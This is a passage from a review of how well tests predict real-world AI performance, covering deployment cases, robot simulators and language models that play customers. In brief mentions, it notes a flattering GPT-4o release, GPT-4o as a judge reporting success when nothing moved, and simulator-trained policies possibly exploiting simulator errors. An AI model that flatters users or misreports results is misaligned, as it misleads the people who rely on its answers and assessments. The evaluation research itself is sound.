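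Unlike these studies, one randomised trial in a single emergency department measured whether the alarm helped patients. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that staff received alerts for 285 patients, while the system silenced them for another 313. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 hours without, and that patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital with alerts, compared with 22.5 without.

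The trial predates the second version, so the model that did badly in Michigan seems to have done some good here. The trial's lead researcher, Yasir Tarabichi, told Case Western Reserve University that studies of the score in isolation do not reflect how hospitals would use it. His argument is reasonable, because a weak predictor can be useful if false alarms cause few problems and true ones bring faster treatment. However, the alerts in this trial also went to a pharmacist, whose involvement may explain part of the benefit.

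### Zillow's house prices

The property website Zillow ran a programme called Zillow Offers, which bought homes, renovated them and resold them. The programme depended on forecasts of what each home would sell for several months later. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

In October the company stopped signing new purchases and blamed a backlog of renovations (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021). In early November it closed the programme and announced that it would cut a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter (Zillow Group, 2021).

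The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in that quarter. Zillow was then hoping to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so its forecasts were about 8% too high. An error that would matter little to a visitor to a property website was too large for a company buying thousands of homes on thin margins.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that the unpredictability of prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". House prices had soared during the pandemic, and a model fitted to a boom will forecast too high if the market cools. Sellers' choices about which offers to accept may have added to the losses. Suppose two identical houses are worth $300,000 each, and the company forecasts $290,000 for one and $310,000 for the other. If it offers each owner the forecast price and both know what their house is worth, only the second owner will sell. The company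 therefore overpays for every house it buys, even though its forecasts are right on average. The size of the write-down is not enough to tell how much of the loss came from this effect and how much from a change in the market.

Zillow had the right reward, since it wanted a profit and its accounts measured profit, but they measured it late. The company bought three homes for each one it sold that quarter, so it was making new forecasts much faster than it could check the old ones.

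### Learned control of cooling systems

Large buildings use chillers, pumps and fans to keep cool, and the best settings change with the weather and the number of people inside. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The agent controlled the cooling at two facilities and cut energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other.

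This task avoids most of the difficulties in the other cases. A meter shows within hours how much energy the system has used, whereas Zillow had to wait months for a sale. The owner wants low energy use at a comfortable temperature and can measure both, so there is less room for a reward gap than with a chatbot. Engineers also know which temperatures and machine settings are safe, and can impose hard limits on the agent's actions.

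The developers still had to learn from limited records and respect the equipment's limits. They also had to find a fair way to measure the savings, because a mild week lowers the energy bill under any controller. Two facilities are too few to show how well the agent would perform in others.

### Which cases become public

Cases like these show that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does. Suppose companies deploy 1,000 systems and 50 of them fail. If 40% of the failures and 2% of the successes lead to a published account, readers will see 20 failures and 19 successes. About half of the published cases are failures, although only 5% of the systems failed.

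The public record seldom includes failures that developers catch before release, so these cases cannot show that testing before release is useless. People heard about the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because it passed its tests and was released. If it had failed them, it would have gone back for more training. Other failures stay hidden because outsiders cannot measure them. Hospital researchers could check Epic's model only because they had its scores and their own patients' records, and Milli and colleagues had to collect Twitter's rankings through their participants' browsers.

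Companies also choose which of their results to publish. Some report their failures, as Anthropic did with Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small shop. But the reported savings from learned cooling come from the system's developers, as do Alibaba's results with its stock agent, and a company whose agent saved nothing has less reason to write a paper about it.

Epic's first sepsis model better shows how much results vary, because several groups tested it on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs in those outside tests from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of the range that Epic had reported. A hospital that relied on any one of those results could have badly misjudged how well the model would work on its own patients.

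## Can a robot simulator predict performance on real robots?

Testing a policy on a real robot arm is slow because someone has to watch each attempt and put the objects back. A simulator can run thousands of attempts unattended. The best current simulators usually rank a strong policy above a weak one, but they are much less reliable for comparing policies of similar quality, and the success rates they predict can be wrong by tens of percentage points. A few dozen real trials can be used to correct a simulated success rate, but combining simulated and real trials reduces the number of real trials needed only if the simulated robot tends to succeed and fail in the same situations as the real one.

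### Paired trials

In a *paired trial*, a tester runs the same policy in the simulator and in reality from matching starting conditions. For example, the tester places a cup and a bowl on a table, lets the robot try to put the cup in the bowl, and then repeats the attempt in the simulator with copies of both objects in the same places. Success is defined the same way in both settings, so if the policy succeeds in 60% of the real runs and 75% of the simulated ones, its model gap is 15 points.

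A simulator can be used to predict a policy's success rate on real robots, how several policies rank, and the ways a policy fails. The success rate helps people decide whether a policy is good enough to use, the ranking is enough to choose the best policy, and the kinds of failure help engineers decide what to fix. A simulator can accurately predict one of these but not the others, so researchers need to measure the accuracy of each separately.

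### Measures of agreement

Suppose researchers test $N$ policies, and policy $i$ has a real success rate $x_i$ and a simulated one $y_i$. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points $(x_i, y_i)$ follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two averages. The result is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their success rates.

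Rank correlation treats every swap between neighbours in the ranking alike, although confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) takes the size of the mistake into account:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\; |x_i - x_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(y_i < y_j) \ne (x_i < x_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the order of policies $i$ and $j$ differs between the simulator and reality, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula finds the largest difference in real performance among the pairs that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, and averages these differences over all policies.

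Suppose three policies have real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and the simulator ranks the top two in the wrong order. Those two each have a violation of 0.2 and the third has none, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. The table compares this score with those of two other invented simulators.

| Simulated success rates | Pearson | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 (half the real rates) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
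| 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 (top two swapped) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 (bottom two swapped) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The first simulator scores perfectly on all three measures, even though its success rates are half the real ones. Someone who needs to know the real success rate therefore also has to check the average difference between simulated and real rates, called the bias in level.

### From pasted photographs to reconstructed rooms

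Most recent tests involve *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot arm movements. These models learn mainly from real images, so they can fail when a simulated scene looks slightly wrong.

SIMPLER, released in 2024, was an early attempt to solve this problem. It placed simulated objects in front of backgrounds copied from real photographs, and its developers adjusted the simulated robot to move like the real one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that SIMPLER's rankings of policies matched the real ones. But a pasted background works only with a fixed camera, and most newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) later tested SIMPLER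 with five newer policies and found an average rank correlation of only 0.40.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the whole scene instead. A user films a room for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a cloud of small coloured discs that can be drawn from any angle, including the wrist camera's. A physics engine uses a solid surface extracted from the same video to calculate what touches what. Creating a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and usually less than an hour in total.

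PolaRiS compares its simulated trials with real ones in six scenes, each with a different task, using four types of policy. In each scene, every policy had 20 real runs and 50 simulated ones, scored with partial credit for progress. The Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.90 across scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one. Nearly all the policies scored 90 to 95% on LIBERO, an older hand-built benchmark, although they ranged from poor to good on the real robot.

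Before testing policies in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues briefly fine-tuned every policy on a mixture of 90% real data and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, so the policies did not practise the test tasks. Without this fine-tuning, the correlation between simulated and real performance was too low to rank the policies.

To find out why, they combined the simulator with a real robot. One policy performed no worse when it saw real images but its arm followed simulated movements. Its performance fell by about 25% over three tasks when it saw simulated images while a real arm moved. So for that policy, flaws in the simulated images mattered more than flaws in the simulated physics. All six tasks involved rigid objects, so the result may not hold for cloth or liquids.

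In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) build a simulated scene from a single video and test policies in it without fine-tuning them on simulated data. They tested five policies on four easier tasks and three policies on three harder ones, mostly with 25 runs per policy in each environment. They also rebuilt their scenes in PolaRiS for comparison. The averages below come from their results for individual policies.

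| Task | Policies | Real success | SimFoundry success | PolaRiS success | SimFoundry correlation | PolaRiS correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 3 | 80% | 33% | 3% | 0.883 | 0.500 |
| Put marker in drawer | 3 | 47% | 8% | 1% | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0% | 0.910 | undefined |
| Serve fruit | 5 | 25% | 30% | 13% | 0.960 | 0.480 |
| Put cup in bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 50% | 0.907 | −0.396 |
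| Put marker in cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 5% | 0.995 | 0.512 |
| Clear table | 5 | 13% | 21% | 3% | 0.810 | −0.037 |

SimFoundry's average correlation is 0.911 and its average MMRV is 0.018. Its success rates are also fairly close to the real ones on the easier tasks, but they are 21 to 47 percentage points too low on the harder tasks, so they can't be used to decide whether a robot is ready to stack dishes.

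The correlations for the harder tasks are also weak evidence. In the trash task, two of the three policies never succeeded in SimFoundry, and the third succeeded in one of its 25 runs. If that run had failed, all three policies would have scored zero and the correlation of 0.910 would have been undefined. Even if a simulator's scores were unrelated to real performance, the correlation across three policies would exceed 0.9 about one time in seven.

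Ranawaka and colleagues found that simulated and real results agreed better on the harder tasks when they started the simulated runs partway through, for example with the drawer already open. The average correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95, and the average simulated success rate on the drawer task rose from 8% to 55%, compared with 47% on the real robot. But the real robot still had to open the drawer. The simulator made the task too hard and the later start made it easier, so the two rates are closer partly because these errors cancel.

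### Why PolaRiS did well in one test and badly in another

PolaRiS's developers reported an average correlation of 0.90, but in the comparison with SimFoundry, PolaRiS's average was only 0.31 over the six tasks where a correlation exists. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference. Ranawaka and colleagues did not fine-tune the policies because they wanted to test existing ones unchanged. They tried one policy that PolaRiS's developers had fine-tuned, which succeeded more often, but excluded it from the comparison.

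The scoring may also have affected the results. PolaRiS's developers gave marks for partial progress, which can separate two weak policies that never finish a task. The comparison counted only complete successes, and in the trash task all three policies scored zero in PolaRiS, so they could not be ranked. The scenes differed too, and SimFoundry's developers built both versions. They refined object positions by hand in the SimFoundry scenes, so SimFoundry's results in these tests were not fully automatic.

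The comparison therefore shows that SimFoundry can rank these policies without altering them, which is useful for a tester who cannot retrain someone else's policy. It doesn't show that SimFoundry is more accurate than PolaRiS would be if used as its developers recommend.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* provides some independent support for fine-tuning. It reports that a small amount raised the average rank correlation of another simulator, REALM, from 0.700 to 0.875. Both that paper and PolaRiS's developers found that too much fine-tuning worsens the agreement between simulated and real results, because the policies begin to fit the simulated demonstrations too closely. Fine-tuning also means that the simulator scores an altered copy of the policy.

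### Simulators that generate video

A learned video simulator takes the latest images and the policy's chosen movement and generates the next images, which go back to the policy. It doesn't need a reconstructed room or a physics engine. Jain and colleagues found that one such model, Ctrl-World, often showed impossible events when the robot touched an object. It also misranked their policies, with an MMRV of 0.22.

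*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Its video model started from the first images of real trials in RoboArena, a benchmark that compares policies on real robots in many settings. The model simulated 4,186 runs by eight policies, and GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, scored each run from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard.

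The thousands of runs make each policy's average more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from just eight policies. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about 0.94 to 0.998. The correlation also depends on how the runs are scored. It was 0.944 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When GPT-4o's scores were reduced to success or failure, it was 0.901, with an interval from about 0.54 to 0.98.

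GPT-4o's scores were too high, averaging about one point above people's scores in about 100 runs that both scored. It sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. Better video would not fix this scoring error. The video itself fails mainly when the gripper touches an object, which may then dissolve or change shape. If this happens at the moment of contact, the scoring rules give the run 3 points. This avoids penalising the policy for the simulator's mistake, but a policy that would have dropped the object gets the same 3 points as one that would have succeeded.

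Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like places such as a spacecraft, a mine and an underwater station. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. They take this as a sign that the simulator could test policies for places where real trials are impractical. However, no robot ran in those places, so the result shows only that changing the background hardly changed the simulated ranking. That would also happen if the simulator missed whatever makes a mine difficult.

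Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a separate small video model for each task, using about 600 recordings of a person moving the robot. They compared four types of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks that included threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and in reality. Simulated and real scores had strong positive correlations on all four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three. The starting arrangements came from the range that the video model had trained on, so the results do not show how the simulator would handle an unfamiliar arrangement.

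| Simulator | What the researchers compared | Agreement with real trials | Bias in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | 4 types of policy, 6 tasks | Average correlation 0.90 after fine-tuning | Much too low without fine-tuning |
| SimFoundry | 3 or 5 policies per task, 7 tasks | Average correlation 0.911 | From 47 points too low to 8 too high |
| RoboWorld | 8 policies, many RoboArena tasks | Correlation 0.989 | Judge about 1 point out of 5 too generous |
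| Interactive World Simulator | 4 types of policy at several stages, 4 tasks | Strong positive correlation | Slightly too high on 3 tasks |

### Choosing between similar policies

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies differ widely in performance. For example, a simulator's errors for five policies might be +5, −5, +5, −5 and +5 percentage points.

| Real success rates | Simulated success rates | Pearson | Rank correlation |
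|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% | 15, 25, 55, 65, 95% | 0.985 | 1.0 |
| 80, 82, 84, 86, 88% | 85, 77, 89, 81, 93% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The simulator is equally accurate in both rows. If its errors are unrelated to the real success rates, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (s_e/s_x)^2}}$$

where $s_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $s_x$ is that of the real success rates. Adding a very bad policy to the test increases $s_x$ and raises the correlation without improving the simulator. Half-trained policies, like those in the tests of the Interactive World Simulator, can have the same effect.

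SimFoundry's results include a similar case, the task of putting a marker in a cup, where the correlation was 0.995. Three policies had real success rates of 92%, 88% and 88%, while the other two had 40% and 28%. The simulator clearly separated these two groups. It also gave the two policies that tied at 88% on the real robot different scores, 88% and 80%, a difference of only two runs in 25.

Engineers improving a policy usually compare versions that differ by a few points. To do this, they need to know the typical size of the simulator's errors, or how well its scores correlate with real-world performance among policies that are similarly close. They can't learn either of these from a correlation across everything from failed prototypes to the best available model.

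### Policies trained in the simulator

The tests above mostly used policies trained on real data, with little or no simulated data. Engineers also want to test policies trained mainly in the simulator. A simulator that ranks policies trained on real data well can be badly wrong when it compares them with policies trained mainly in simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues trained three versions of π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, to put a marker in a drawer.

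| Training data for the task | Success in SimFoundry | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 60% | 20% |
| Real only | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 92% |

The version that learned the task from simulated data only performs better in the simulator than the one that learned it from real data only, but worse on real robots. When the three corresponding versions of an older policy, π0, are included, the correlation between simulated and real performance on this task is only 0.31, compared with 0.915 when all the policies had learned the task from real data.

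This may be because each version does best with the kind of images and physics it learned from, though exploiting errors in the simulator could have the same result. The gap between simulated and real success rates can be extreme. A policy for a two-armed robot, trained only in SimFoundry, threw away the trash in 97% of its simulated runs and none of its real ones. Training on nine additional simulated versions of the objects left the simulated rate at 97% but raised the real one to 28%.

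### Failing for the same reasons

A simulator that ranks policies correctly may still mislead engineers about what to improve. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* examines this with five policies and nine tasks in three simulators and on real robots. The researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle. They scored each change by how much it hurt a policy, from 0 for the least harmful to 1 for the most harmful. For example, if a policy had success rates of 70%, 50%, 60% and 30% under the four changes, the changes would score 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1.

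| Average harm | Lighting or image | Layout | Instruction | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

VLA-Arena would lead an engineer to work on layouts, even though new objects cause more trouble in reality. But when the instructions changed, it ranked the five policies in the same order as the real-world tests did. When the lighting or image changed, its rank correlation with reality was 0. How well a simulator predicts real performance can therefore depend on the kind of change being tested.

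REALM was best both at ranking the policies and at reproducing their weaknesses. The paper recommends that designers aim for realistic failures as well as realistic scenes. The advice is sensible, but the evidence linking the two abilities comes from only three simulators. The real-robot results are also noisy, with five runs for each combination of policy, task and change.

### Correcting a biased simulator

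A simulator with a known bias can still help to estimate a success rate. Badithela and colleagues' method, *SureSim*, runs a policy many times in the simulator and repeats a random sample of those situations on a real robot. It then adds the average paired difference to the simulated average:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar f_{\text{all}} + (\bar Y - \bar f_{\text{paired}})$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the average over the large set of simulated runs, and $\bar Y$ and $\bar f_{\text{paired}}$ are the real and simulated averages in the paired trials.

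Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds in 62% of the real runs and 78% of the simulated ones. Its estimated success rate on real robots is 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.78) = 0.64.

The estimate is 2 points above the real average of 0.62 because the 50 situations seem to have been a little harder than usual. The policy succeeded in 78% of them in the simulator, compared with 80% overall. If the simulator's bias is the same in every situation, it cancels out.

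### When the correction saves real trials

The correction removes the bias but can add noise. Whether it helps depends on how often the real and simulated runs in a pair have the same result. Both simulators below fit the example above, with 31 real successes and 39 simulated ones in 50 pairs.

| Invented results of 50 pairs | Simulator that tracks reality | Simulator unrelated to reality |
|---|---|---|
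| Both runs succeed | 30 | 24 |
| Only the real run succeeds | 1 | 7 |
| Only the simulated run succeeds | 9 | 15 |
| Both runs fail | 10 | 4 |
| Estimated success rate | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Standard error | 0.060 | 0.092 |
| Real trials alone that would be as precise | 65 | 28 |

With the first simulator, 50 real trials are as informative as 65 without one. The second simulator makes the estimate worse than using the 50 real results alone, which have a standard error of 0.069.

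With plenty of simulated runs, the correction reduces the uncertainty only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do. If simulated and real results are equally variable, their correlation must be above 0.5. This correlation is across situations for a single policy, while the earlier tests measured correlations across policies, so a simulator could rank eight policies perfectly and still fail to predict which cups one of them will drop.

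Badithela and colleagues tested the method on two policies that picked up objects, drawing 60 paired trials at a time from a collection of about 120 real objects.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation in paired trials | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only to pick up a tomato, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Fine-tuned π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Fine-tuned π0, three positions | −0.05 | None |

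The last two rows show how much the simulator's predictive accuracy depends on which positions are tested. The fourth position was hard in both environments, which helped the simulator predict where π0 would fail. π0 did well from all the other positions, and with the fourth excluded, the simulator could not predict the small differences between them.

Even these correlations took some care to achieve, because the same robot can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same start. For each real start, the researchers averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions. They also used the same random seed in both environments.

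Additional simulated runs soon stop helping much, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the paired difference. In the invented example, increasing the simulated runs from 1,000 to a million would make the 50 pairs as informative as 68 real trials, up from 65. For π0 with four positions, almost all of SureSim's gain came from about the first 500 additional simulated runs.

*Control variates*, the method that Hemo and colleagues applied to the updates of a learning algorithm, can make better use of a weak simulator. Here the method multiplies the adjustment by a weight $\beta$:

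$$\text{estimate} = \bar Y + \beta\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{paired}})$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is SureSim's estimate. When there are many simulated runs, the best $\beta$ is the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated results. For the first invented simulator it is about 0.68, and the 50 pairs then give an estimate as precise as one from about 73 real trials. For the second it is close to 0, so the simulated results get almost no weight and do little to make the estimate worse.

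The drawback is that the tester has to estimate both the weight and the remaining uncertainty from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues warn that the estimated uncertainty can be too small. They checked this with two simulators that had different lighting, treating one as "reality". As they added simulated runs, the control variate intervals seemed to contain the true value less often than they should. At higher confidence levels, these intervals were also no longer narrower than intervals from real trials alone, while SureSim's still were. SureSim's intervals also keep their guarantee when there are few trials.

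That guarantee assumes that the paired situations are a random sample of all the simulated situations. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because they did not have thousands of real objects with matching digital copies. For the additional simulated runs, they used objects from a separate digital library, leaving out kinds that were missing from the real collection. If the library's objects were easier to grasp than those in the paired trials, the method would correct for the difference as if it were bad luck in those trials, and raise the estimate too much.

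The correction also applies only to the policy in the paired trials. On the cup-and-bowl task, SimFoundry's success rate for π0 was 32 percentage points too low. Its rate for GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia, matched the real rate of 92%, so adding π0's correction would predict a success rate of 124%.

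## Can simulated people and businesses stand in for real ones?

Language models that play customers, colleagues or shopkeepers can expose faults in an agent and help developers decide which versions to test live. The success rates they produce are less reliable. On one set of customer-service tasks, an agent succeeded in 63.6% of attempts with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated businesses are harder to judge because few agents have run both a real business and its simulated counterpart under similar conditions.

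### Why language models play the customers

A customer's reply depends on what the agent has just written, so a fixed script stops making sense once the agent does something unexpected. Real people can adapt, but testing with them is slow and expensive, and a bad agent may harm them. Developers therefore often have a second language model play the customer. The model receives written instructions, such as to return an air purifier without knowing the order number, and continues the conversation until the agent meets the customer's request or the customer gives up.

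A robot simulator's physics engine keeps a cup from sinking through a table, and engineers can measure friction and enter the value. No physical law determines how long a customer will put up with a slow agent, or whether a shop will have a part in stock. A language model playing the customer or the shop can give any plausible answer, and a different one the next time. The only way to find out whether its answers are realistic is to compare them with what real people and businesses do.

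### Real people in place of simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. The researchers had 451 Americans play the customers, with three people attempting each of the 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations with the agent, GPT-5.2. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 language models as the customers.

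The table compares people with one of those models, GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing the plan or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at the start and to complain less than real people. In one task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip.

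Such customers are easier to serve. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the task instructions badly.

Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 scored it 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale of how human it seemed, though GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

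Zhou and colleagues combine six kinds of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

| Part of the index | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
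| Complaints and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the difference. Style includes how often a customer uses dashes, which probably has little effect on whether the agent can process a refund. DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost as close to people on success rates as one group of people was to another. The index is therefore a better measure of how human a simulator seems than of how well it predicts an agent's results.

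More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and a more detailed prompt did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and success rates with it as the customer moved further from those with people.

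This study tested only one agent with real people, so the results do not show whether tests with simulated customers would rank several agents correctly. If a simulator added 14 points to every agent's success rate, the best agent would still score highest. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

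### The automatic reward and the users' verdicts

τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the database ends up in the expected state, and 0 otherwise. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues also asked the person whether the agent had completed the task. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost the same for both groups of conversations.

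Taken at face value, these figures mean that the reward didn't match the users' judgment of success in nearly half the conversations. The overall success rates don't show this because they are similar, at about 68% according to the users and 63.6% according to the reward.

However, the users were not always right. They could read the conversation but not check the database, so some may have missed a mistake in their order. Others asked for something company policy did not allow. When users reported that the agent had clearly explained such a refusal, it had earned the reward 81% of the time. In those rewarded cases, the agent did its job even though the customer left without a refund. The reward can also be wrong, since earlier audits found faults in τ-bench's tasks and grading. A company would have to look at both measures and at a sample of the cases where they disagree.

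### Different groups of users

A single simulated customer also hides differences between real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

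The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, from zero to five. Its overall simulated success rate was therefore 50%. The last column shows the gap between the real and simulated success rates at each level, averaged over the six levels.

| Users | Success rate | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
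| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the overall rate is almost exactly the simulated 50%, but the gap at each level averages 11.7 points. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably hard but possible. This affects every group in the same way, so it does not explain why the simulation was less accurate for AAVE speakers.

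The difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the difference was 19 points, but that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The researchers could not separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not significant.

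An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulator and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulator could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

Simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 22 of the simulated conversations but only 11 of those with people. When the customers were people, the failure was usually caused by something the customer did, such as misunderstanding a question or leaving out part of the request. A good agent should be able to recover from some of these mistakes, but it gets less practice at doing so with simulated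 customers.

### From two workers in Cairo to a simulated city

A test of an agent that manages people may have to simulate much more than a customer. Ahmed and Khalil based their simulated city, Memphis, on a real trial in October 2026, in which they had GPT-6.1 Sol direct two paid workers in Cairo over a messaging app. The model had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps built as possible, and two were built.

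Shops caused many of the delays. In 12 of 19 cases, the shop had too few of an item, the wrong kind or none when a worker first asked for it. But the agent's own decisions did more damage. One shop had five folding stands at 180 pounds each, but the agent bought only one and never got the other four. It later sent parts for six more lamps to a technician across the city, although it had no stands for the lamps. This cost 600 pounds in labour and 865 in rides.

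Memphis covers the first two shifts. One language model, again GPT-6.1 Sol, simulates the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. It receives the real chats and a file of facts, such as which shops exist and what they stock. Everything the workers saw stays the same in every trial. For each version of the city, Ahmed and Khalil draw new values from plausible ranges for most other facts that an agent is likely to ask about.

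In one early trial without such a file, the simulated workers could not find the delivery address, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. In another, they found it easily. The model also tended to make the agent's task too easy. An untested lamp made of light strips inside cardboard tubes worked every time, and the workers made only harmless mistakes. Ahmed and Khalil therefore told the model how often real setbacks had occurred, and wrote a program that randomly chooses when a worker makes a mistake and what kind.

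They tested two agents, with and without a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them.

| Agent | Trials in each condition | Lamps without the hint | Lamps with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

The hint shows that the task is possible in the simulation and that GPT-6.1 Sol's main difficulty was finding out how to do it. The table is weaker evidence about which agent is better, because Ahmed and Khalil wrote the hint around GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes, and the same model also runs the city and grades the lamps.

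Without the hint, both agents often repeated mistakes from the real attempt, such as buying too few stands or giving up the search for a scarce part. Some of this resemblance is built in, because stands are scarce in Memphis for the same reason they were scarce for the workers. The real attempt had produced no lamps by the end of its second shift, which is consistent with an average of 1.0 in the simulation. However, the real agent made only one attempt, and it was planning for five shifts.

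### Checking the simulated city

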